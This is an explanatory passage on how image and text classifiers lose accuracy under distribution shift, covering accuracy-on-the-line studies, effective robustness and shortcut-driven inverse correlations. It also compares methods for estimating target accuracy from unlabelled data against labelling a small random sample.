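*Accuracy on the Line* extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models and five source datasets. The models ranged from modern image networks to much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, which gives an image the label of the training images most like it. The table shows some of the results.

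| Source data | Target data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with ImageNet pictures | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
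| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size or training time moved it along the line, as did training it on 1% to 80% of the usual images.

A high R² is easier to reach when the models differ widely in accuracy, as they did here. It does not guarantee that source scores will identify the better of two strong models when those scores are nearly equal. The hundred BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained had nearly equal scores on MNLI but very different ones on HANS. Among Liu and Ritter's name taggers, old scores predicted new ones only moderately well.

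Each target also has its own line. A line fits the scores well on both ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but ImageNet-trained networks lost far more accuracy on ObjectNet. Someone who knew only the ImageNetV2 line would have badly underestimated the loss on ObjectNet, although the same models would probably have scored highest.

In *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Miller (2022) wrote new test questions for SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles, using passages from three other kinds of text. All the models lost accuracy, but their new scores lay close to a line when plotted against their original scores, and their order often stayed the same. Miller similarly concludes that scores are unreliable on new data but rankings are more dependable.

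### Shifts without a clean line

The worst fit in *Accuracy on the Line* was for Camelyon17, the tissue slides from different hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance on this two-class task, to 95% at the new one. Their source scores couldn't be used to predict which of them would fall to chance.

Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the spread, but heavily altering the training images at random reduced it. The researchers suspect that the spread arises partly because images from the same slide are similar, which makes a large test set behave like a much smaller one. When they imitated this similarity with near-copies of CIFAR-10 images, the spread grew.

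Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. A line also fails when the test images are chosen because a particular model got them wrong, as in ImageNet-A, where that model was a ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50, which scores 76% on ImageNet, were close to chance on ImageNet-A. For stronger models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet went with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A, so a line fitted to the weaker models would have predicted almost none of this improvement.

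### Why there might be a line at all

The theoretical bounds on target error only restrict the target accuracy to a band around the source accuracy. The band is usually very wide, so the bounds do not predict a line. *Accuracy on the Line* gives a simple model in which a line appears.

Suppose there are two equally common classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. The inputs in each class are normally distributed around a centre, μ for one class and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ answers according to the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is then

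source accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

so the probit of its accuracy is the distance from a class centre to the decision boundary, measured in standard deviations. In the target data, let the centre move to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and let the standard deviation become γσ. It follows that

target probit = (α/γ) × source probit + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ/‖θ‖

The second term depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with Δ. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term is close to zero. With 100,000 dimensions, β = 0.5 and σ = γ = 1, it stays below 0.005 with 95% probability. Classifiers therefore all lie almost exactly on one line with slope α/γ. If α is 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% source accuracy has a target probit of 1.4, or 91.9% accuracy.

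This model is far simpler than real photographs, and its line always passes through 50% on both axes, so it could not produce the −0.6 in the worked example. But it correctly predicts one case in which classifiers do not share a line. If the source varies more in some directions than in others, adding equal noise in all directions does most harm to classifiers that rely on the directions with little variation. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding noise that varied in the same directions as the pictures, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

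The derivation also assumes that Δ is independent of the classifier. This assumption fails if the pretraining data contain information about the shift, which can lift a model above the line, or if the shift affects exactly the features that the classifier relies on.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues call a model's height above the line its *effective robustness*:

effective robustness = target accuracy − β(source accuracy)

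where β(x) is now the target accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with source accuracy x. In the worked example, the line predicts 57.9% for a model with 84.1% source accuracy. If such a model scored 65% on the target, its effective robustness would be 7.1 points. Model C would have an effective robustness of zero if it scored the predicted 84.1%, even though it would be 19 points more accurate on the target.

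A model can therefore be above the line and still be a poor choice. Networks trained to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to their input averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of video frames. But among ResNet-50 networks, those with this training averaged 8.5 points lower accuracy on the shifted frames than those without it.

Most techniques intended to make image models more robust did not make them more robust to the natural shifts. Effective robustness to artificially corrupted images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Training on larger and more varied data was the main technique that helped, though the gains were uneven. EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million additional images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted from the line. A ResNet-101 trained on the same collection was slightly less accurate than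 predicted. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet objects, the largest gain from more data was 29.1 points.

Taori and colleagues trained models on subsets of ImageNet ranging from a thirty-second to half of the dataset. More data of the same kind changed accuracy but not effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on images and their captions from the web, and it had high effective robustness on many natural shifts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes this to the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested what in the data mattered. The study sorted LAION, a large public collection of web images, into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings, and trained CLIP on only one kind. CLIP's ability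 to generalise to the other kind fell to about the level of ImageNet-trained models. Its advantage thus seems to have come largely from training on images like those in the test sets, since drawings are hardly unfamiliar to a model trained on millions of them.

Fine-tuning can cancel the extra robustness gained from pretraining. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the source data were more accurate than networks trained from scratch, but both fell on the same line relating source accuracy to target accuracy. On iWildCam, the pretrained networks followed a different line. *Accuracy on the Line* suggests that ImageNet's more varied viewpoints may help with new cameras, whereas satellite images are always taken from overhead.

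Networks trained on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10 fell on a different line. Their scores on the original and rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets were closer together, though still slightly lower on the rebuilt set. The researchers infer that part of the usual drop comes from training on CIFAR-10 and part from the rebuilt set's images being harder for current methods.

### Higher source accuracy with lower target accuracy

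The classifiers for cows and camels show how a line relating target accuracy to source accuracy can slope downwards. The classifier that used the ground was slightly more accurate on the source photographs than the one that used shape, but far less accurate on the target photographs, so a developer who chose by source accuracy would pick the wrong one.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found an inverse relation between source and target accuracy in several real datasets. (In the title, "ID", or in-distribution, corresponds to the source, and "OOD", or out-of-distribution, to the target.) In those cases, improving a model's source accuracy brought smaller and smaller gains on the target and eventually losses. The researchers also point out that many earlier studies kept only the models with the best source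 scores. This discards the models that do best on the target, so such studies can't reveal an inverse relation.

Zech and colleagues trained pneumonia networks on uneven mixtures of data from two hospitals. The pattern was similar, in that networks with higher scores at those hospitals had lower scores in Indiana. But each network had different training data, so this is not a trend line for models trained on one source dataset.

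*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mislabelled training examples can also produce an inverse relation. If the relevant features of an input indicate its true label, a classifier can fit a wrong label only by using *nuisance features*, which are unrelated to the class. Relying on them may reduce accuracy on the source only slightly. Sanyal and colleagues prove that a linear classifier's target error must be large under certain conditions on the label noise and the nuisance features.

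Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of one relevant feature, worth +1 or −1 depending on the class, and 10,000 nuisance features with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. In the source data, each nuisance feature varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Together they add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 × 0.5 × √10,000 = 0.5, so the classifier is right 97.7% of the time.

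Now suppose the average of each nuisance feature shifts by 0.02 in the target data. If the directions are random, the shifts almost cancel and accuracy barely changes, as in the theory behind the line. If each shift has the same sign as the feature's weight, together they add 0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 2 to every score. The classifier then labels nearly all negative cases positive, and its accuracy is 51% if the classes are equally common. A classifier that ignored the nuisance features would lose no accuracy.

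### Benchmarks in which the shortcut still works

Researchers compare methods for avoiding shortcuts on *domain generalisation* benchmarks, where they train a classifier on data from some sources and test it on data from another. On many of these benchmarks, ordinary training does as well as any method designed to avoid shortcuts, and accuracy on the new source rises with accuracy on the training sources. These results might suggest that shortcuts seldom do harm in practice.

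In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead that a classifier can keep using shortcuts in these benchmarks because the target data do not change them in a way that hurts accuracy. They derive conditions under which a shift would expose a classifier's reliance on a shortcut, and prove that the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition, which is that the link between the shortcut and the label must reverse in the target data or become weak enough relative to the noise.

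Some shortcuts still work at a new hospital, such as the chest drains that pneumothorax classifiers rely on. Classifiers that detect drains better would score higher at both the old and new hospitals, so plotting one score against the other could give a clean, rising line even though all of the classifiers fail on untreated patients.

Salaudeen and colleagues found that most leading benchmarks still showed a linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original data and their accuracy on the new data. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), these included many of the image datasets in the DomainBed and WILDS collections. The researchers recommend prioritizing benchmarks without this relationship and looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break the usual associations.

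The absence of a line is weaker evidence than this recommendation may suggest. A shift that exposes a shortcut removes the line, but plain noise also removed it on CIFAR-10, where no shortcut had reversed. The scatter on Camelyon17 might arise partly because images from the same slide are similar. A benchmark designer would still have to identify the shortcut and check that its relation to the label had changed. A clean line also remains useful for its original purpose, predicting average accuracy on that particular target.

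### Subgroups in the target data

Even when models' accuracies on the source and target datasets fall close to a straight line, the target dataset can contain many examples on which the better models do worse. Suppose model A is right on 80% of ordinary target pictures and 60% of those where a shortcut misleads, while model B is right on 95% and 40%. If a fifth of the pictures are misleading, A scores 76% overall and B scores 84%. A overtakes B only when misleading pictures make up more than about 43% of the total.

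In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for such groups with a method called OODSelect. They trained hundreds or thousands of models on each source dataset and recorded which target examples each model got right. They then used optimisation to search for a subset of a given size on which source and target accuracy had the most negative correlation. They tested each subset on models that they had not used to choose it. The table gives the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

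| Target data | Models | Target examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
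| Sketches (PACS) | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the models predicted whether an image showed any abnormality. The correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 over all the target images, but −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. Models with better overall scores did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. In the wildlife photographs, the selected images tended to show partly hidden animals or come from infrared cameras, while the excluded ones looked more like the training images.

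The correlation was close to zero on the images that most models got wrong, so the selected images are not just the hardest ones. Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the full set. The negative correlation weakened but persisted when the researchers selected the images using one family of network designs and tested another family on them.

However, the search could pick any examples that produced a negative correlation, and labelling errors could produce one without any shortcut. In a two-class task, a model that classifies a mislabelled picture correctly is marked wrong, so better models score lower on such pictures. The three largest shares in the table all come from two-class tasks. The near-zero correlation on the most misclassified images does not rule out labelling errors, because almost every model fails on those images and their scores barely differ.

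Salaudeen and colleagues compared the X-ray subset with patients' records and found that it differed from the full set in sex, race and the presence of medical devices, among other things. Most of the other datasets had no such records, and when the researchers used AI models to describe what the selected images had in common, the answers were inconsistent. For those datasets, the subsets show that the model that is best on average can be the wrong choice for many of the images, but they don't show which cue is responsible.

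## Estimating the loss from unlabelled target data

Fitting a trend line across models requires testing at least some of them on labelled target data. Someone who wants to use a classifier at a new hospital often has only the classifier, labelled examples from its source and many unlabelled cases from the new site. Several methods estimate target accuracy from these alone. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no such method can work for every kind of shift, so each relies on an assumption about how the target differs from the source.

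### Average confidence and how it changes

Most classifiers give every class a probability, and the highest is the classifier's *confidence* in its answer. A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If a classifier is calibrated on the target data, its average confidence there equals its accuracy. But neural networks are often overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) gives examples of a network that confidently misclassified animals of breeds and species missing from its training data.

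Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, use the change in average confidence instead:

estimated target accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence)

The *difference of confidences* method assumes that a classifier is overconfident by the same amount on the source and target data. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate on the source data with an average confidence of 87%, so it is overconfident by 7 points. If its average confidence on the target data is 75%, its estimated accuracy there is 80 − (87 − 75) = 68%.

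Guillory and colleagues tested 12 ImageNet networks on six natural shifts, including rebuilt test sets, video frames and sketches. Accuracy fell by 23 points on average. Estimating accuracy from average confidence gave a mean error of 9.2 points, and estimating it from the difference of confidences gave 7.2. The latter error fell to 5.0 points when the researchers first used labelled, artificially corrupted images to learn how much accuracy usually changes with confidence. Errors were largest on sketches and other artistic renditions.

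They also tried ImageNet-A, whose images were selected because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong. The networks lost 87 points there on average. The best method was off by 39 points, or by 29 when the researchers fitted it to natural shifts instead of artificial ones. The true accuracy averaged at most 13%, so errors this large must mostly be overestimates of accuracy. When fitted to artificial shifts, the method detected a large loss but put it at roughly 48 points instead of 87.

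A single correction for overconfidence can also be wrong for a rare class. If a classifier is overconfident by 5 points when it answers "healthy" and by 30 when it answers "ill", the average correction mainly reflects the more common "healthy" answers. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore calculates a separate correction for each predicted class.

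### A threshold on confidence

Garg and colleagues count confident predictions instead of averaging confidence. Their method, *average thresholded confidence*, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source predictions above it equals the source accuracy. It then estimates target accuracy as the share of target predictions above the same threshold. The table shows ten invented predictions from each dataset, in order of confidence.

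| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source confidence (%) | 99 | 98 | 97 | 95 | 93 | 90 | 86 | 80 | 70 | 62 |
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Target confidence (%) | 97 | 94 | 90 | 85 | 78 | 72 | 68 | 60 | 55 | 51 |

Eight of the ten source predictions are correct, so the threshold must be set so that eight predictions have confidence above it. Any value between 70% and 80% works, such as 75%. Five of the ten target predictions have confidence above 75%, so the estimated accuracy is 50%. For the same predictions, average confidence gives an estimate of 75% and the difference of confidences gives 68%.

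The threshold does not have to separate right answers from wrong ones. The fifth source prediction is above it but wrong, and the ninth is below it but right. These two mistakes cancel out, and the method assumes that such mistakes also cancel out in the target data.

Garg and colleagues compared the methods after adjusting each classifier's confidence to match its accuracy on the source data. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points. The agreement method, in the third column of figures, uses a second network.

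| | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement of two networks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Handwritten digits, other collections | 14.8 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
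| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The threshold method had the lowest error in every row. Here it used entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, instead of the highest probability. But all the methods did much worse on new subtypes, where the classes stay the same but the test images show kinds of animal or object missing from the training data. A move to a new place can easily cause this shift, for example when a wildlife classifier has to label a species of deer that was not in its training data.

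### Agreement between models

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points disagree on some inputs, and on source data the share of inputs they disagree on closely tracks their error rate. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) describes the simplest use of this, which is to estimate the networks' accuracy on the target data as their rate of agreement there.

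The estimate is right only if the networks disagree as often as one of them is wrong. If they make the same mistake, they agree, and the method counts it as a correct answer. This probably explains the error of 17.9 points on Amazon reviews, where both networks started from the same pretrained language model. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared nine existing estimators on 18 groups of image shifts. The agreement method had the largest average error, 14.9 points.

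Baek and colleagues (2022) proposed a refinement that uses several models and the trend lines from the previous section. They plot how often pairs of models agree on the target against how often they agree on the source, again as probits. Suppose one pair agrees on 84.1% of source inputs and 57.9% of target inputs, and another on 93.3% and 72.6%. These figures match the accuracies of models A and B in the earlier example, so they give the same line and the same estimate for model C, but without target labels.

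This approach assumes that accuracy follows the same line as agreement, so it is of little use when models' accuracies do not lie on a line, as on the tissue slides from a new hospital.

### Why a shortcut can go unnoticed

The classifier that used the ground to tell cows from camels fell from 95% accuracy on the source to 10% on the target. In both sets, half the photographs show grass and half show sand. If the ground is equally clear in both, the classifier's confidences have the same distribution, even though far fewer of its answers are right on the target. The difference of confidences and the threshold method would therefore estimate its target accuracy at 95%, as would average confidence if the classifier is calibrated on the source. A second network that also relies on the ground would agree with it as often on the target as on the source, so their rate of agreement would not reveal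 the loss either.

A classifier that relies only partly on the shortcut is easier to assess. Garg and colleagues analyse a simple model of such a classifier, which can be illustrated with an example. The classifier's score is positive when it is right and negative when it is wrong, and its confidence depends on the score's distance from zero. A real feature adds between 0 and 4 points, spread evenly, and a shortcut adds 1 point when it indicates the correct label and subtracts 1 when it misleads.

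If the shortcut is right, the score is at least 1. If it misleads, the score lies between −1 and 3, and the classifier is wrong in a quarter of those cases. A quarter of the misleading cases also have a score between −0.5 and 0.5, so a confidence threshold at a distance of 0.5 from zero gives the correct error rate. This holds however often the shortcut misleads. If the share of misleading cases rises from 10% in the source to 80% in the target, both the true error and the estimate rise from 2.5% to 20%.

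Now suppose that the real feature is also weaker in the target and adds only between 0 and 1 point. Whenever the shortcut misleads, the score is then between −1 and 0 and the classifier is wrong, but its confidence falls below the threshold in only half of these cases. If the shortcut misleads in 80% of cases, the true accuracy is 20% but the method estimates 60%, because the classifier is confident in many of its wrong answers.

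### A second model trained to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) took a more pessimistic approach. They train a second model, the *critic*, to give the same answers as the classifier on source data and different answers on target data. If the critic can do both, the source data leave open which of the two is right on the target, and the classifier may be wrong wherever they disagree. The resulting bound is

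target error ≤ source error + (disagreement on target − disagreement on source) + sampling term

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) sets out the assumptions. The correct labels must follow the same rule in both datasets, which excludes concept shift. The gap in the classifier's disagreement with the critic must also be at least as large as the gap in its disagreement with the correct labels. The sampling term, which allows for chance, is about 4.8 points with 5,000 examples from each dataset and an accepted failure rate of 1%.

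For the cows and camels, a critic could identify the animals by shape. It would disagree with the ground-based classifier on 5% of the source photographs and 90% of the target photographs. Without the sampling term, the bound would be 5 + (90 − 5) = 90%, which equals the true error. But researchers usually build the critic on the classifier's internal features or its final scores. If these contain no information about shape, the critic cannot learn to identify the animals that way.

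Mishra and Liu also modified the method. When source and target inputs look alike, the original training pushes the critic to agree on source examples and disagree on similar target examples. Their version trains another classifier to tell source from target, and gives little weight to disagreement on target examples that could have come from the source. They compared both versions with other methods on image datasets and one set of online comments. In the table, an estimate is "safe" if it does not exceed the true accuracy.

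| | Average error (points) | Safe estimates | Average excess when unsafe (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% | 11.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 16% | 12.3 |
| Threshold | 6.6 | 29% | 8.2 |
| Critic, using internal features | 28.4 | 100% | – |
| Critic, using final scores | 15.3 | 99% | 1.7 |
| Modified critic, using final scores | 11.9 | 93% | 2.9 |

The threshold method was the most accurate on average but overestimated accuracy in 71% of cases. For a hospital deciding whether to trust a classifier, the critic's larger errors may be preferable because nearly all of them are underestimates. The modified version came closer to the true accuracy but produced a few more overestimates. It improved little on the original where the true accuracy was low.

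Both versions were much less reliable for classifiers trained to represent source and target inputs similarly. Only 75% of the original critic's estimates and 73% of the modified critic's were safe for these classifiers, although the bound is supposed to hold 99% of the time. Such training can discard information that the critic needs. The example from Zhao and colleagues, in which matching the inputs left the labels reversed, is an extreme case.

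### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) estimates a classifier's accuracy on target data from its *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. The conversion loses information, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The method places reference points, or *anchors*, among the logits of held-out source examples. Each anchor raises or lowers the estimated chance that a nearby prediction is correct, and its influence fades with distance. A prediction far from every anchor is given the same chance of being correct as a random guess. The method then averages these chances over all target examples to estimate the accuracy.

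The method assumes that predictions with similar logits are equally likely to be right in both datasets. Some of its average errors, in percentage points, are below.

| | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Threshold | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 6.6 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 13.3 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
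| Office objects from other image sources | 38.7 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 7.8 |

Anchors gave less accurate estimates than the threshold on the first two shifts but far more accurate ones on the last two. The cautious treatment of unfamiliar examples may partly explain this. The method still tended to overestimate accuracy under the most extreme image corruptions. It would also fail for the ground-based classifier, whose logits look the same whether it is right or wrong.

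Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, add a second clue, which is how evenly a classifier spreads its answers over the classes. After a shift, a network may give the same few answers to nearly everything, often with high confidence. The researchers put the predicted probabilities in a matrix P, with a row for each of n examples and a column for each of k classes, and calculate

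score = (sum of the singular values of P) / √(min(n, k) × n)

The sum of the singular values, or *nuclear norm*, is large when each row gives one class a high probability and that class varies across rows. With four examples and two classes, the score is 1 if the classifier is certain of every prediction and predicts each class twice. It is 0.71 if the classifier is certain that all four examples belong to one class, and 0.5 if it gives both classes a probability of 50% for every example.

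Across four groups of image datasets, this score explained an average of 98% of the variation in true accuracy, compared with 89% for the threshold method and 86% for average confidence. These figures measure how closely accuracy follows a fitted line, not how far an estimate is from the true accuracy, and fitting the line requires labelled test sets. The score was also less reliable when the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where a classifier that finds few cases of a rare disease may be correct.

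Li and colleagues add information from a foundation model such as CLIP. They first rescale CLIP's scores so that its probabilities match the classifier's as closely as possible. They then average the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model on each image, and measure how well the classifier's answer fits the averaged probabilities. Finally, they use source data to choose a threshold for this fit, as Garg and colleagues do.

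The new method's average error over the 18 groups of shifts was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the best existing method. It was best on six groups. On natural shifts of CIFAR-10 its error was 2.1 points, while every existing method had an error of at least 7. On handwritten digits its error was 12.4 points, but average confidence was off by only 2.0.

When the researchers replaced CLIP's output with random probabilities, the average error rose only from 6.5 to 8.1 points, still slightly below the 8.5 of the plain threshold method. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the threshold. A foundation model could still expose a classifier's shortcut if it does not use the same one; CLIP, for example, might recognise a cow on sand. Such a model offers less protection if it has learned the same association from the web, or if its training covered little of the task, as may be the case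 with tissue slides.

### Whether the tests include collapses

Many of these results come from ImageNet-C and similar sets of artificially degraded images. Some of these shifts cause large losses. In the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, ResNet-50's relative loss on images with altered contrast was 88%. But the collapses in these tests are mostly relatively easy to detect. A badly blurred image contains less information about every class, so a classifier's confidence usually falls along with its accuracy. A misleading background or a hospital's marker can leave the image clear, so confidence may stay high even when accuracy falls.

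Average errors also combine results for small and large accuracy losses, so a low average is weak evidence that a method can predict a large loss. In the exceptions, methods based on confidence missed the true accuracy by at least 29 points on ImageNet-A and by 34 to 42 points on the office objects.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the methods could rank 45 models by accuracy on Camelyon17, the tissue slides from a new hospital. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.19 for average confidence, 0.11 for the threshold and 0.05 for the difference of confidences. These three methods could barely distinguish models that worked from those that did not. The nuclear norm reached 0.77, which is useful for choosing a model but does not give its accuracy.

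### Labelling a hundred target cases

Garg and colleagues name the straightforward alternative, which is to label some target data and count the errors. They consider it too expensive and slow in general, particularly if the target keeps changing. But a single estimate takes few labels. If a classifier's true accuracy is a and someone labels n randomly chosen cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately

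1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

The margin is largest when a is 50%, at 9.8 percentage points with 100 cases and 4.9 with 400. These figures hold for any kind of shift, including concept shift and shortcuts, because they depend only on random sampling and correct labels.

This is usually enough to detect a collapse. Suppose a classifier with two equally common classes classified 95% of the source data correctly but only 60 of 100 target cases. Its target accuracy is probably between 50% and 70%, which is below the 72.5% that marks a collapse.

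An accuracy estimate from a labelled random sample has an average error smaller than its 95% margin. With 40 labelled cases, the average error is at most about 6.3 points, slightly less than the 6.5 points of the best method in the comparison by Li and colleagues. Methods without labels can do better on favourable shifts. A sample might need around 2,500 labels to match the threshold method's average error of 0.8 points on natural shifts of ImageNet. But a user with no target labels cannot tell whether a shift is favourable.

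The sample has to be random. A hundred X-rays from one ward may not represent the hospital, and a hundred frames from one wildlife camera may all show the same deer. Similar cases carry less information than independent ones, so the real margin of error is wider than the formula gives. For a name tagger, sentences from many documents make a better sample than one long report in which the same company appears on every page.

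The margin also applies only to overall accuracy. If 1% of patients have a disease, a random sample of 100 contains one such patient on average and none 37% of the time, so it provides almost no information about how many cases the classifier misses. Finding 100 patients with the disease by random sampling would take about 10,000 labels. Labelling more of the patients the classifier flagged gives a better estimate of precision but does not find missed cases, which are all among the patients it did not flag. Small groups, such as patients with a collapsed lung who have not yet received a drain, cause the same difficulty.

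F1 has no such simple margin because it depends on how many names the sampled text contains and how they cluster. A tagger that only memorises names gives a quick comparison, but scoring it also requires labelled target text.

A labelled sample describes the period it came from. If the hospital buys a new X-ray machine or changes its rules for recording a diagnosis, the old estimate may no longer hold. A sudden change in the classifier's average confidence or mix of answers on unlabelled data is a reason to draw another labelled sample. Periodic labelled samples are still necessary, because the correct labels can change without affecting the classifier's output.
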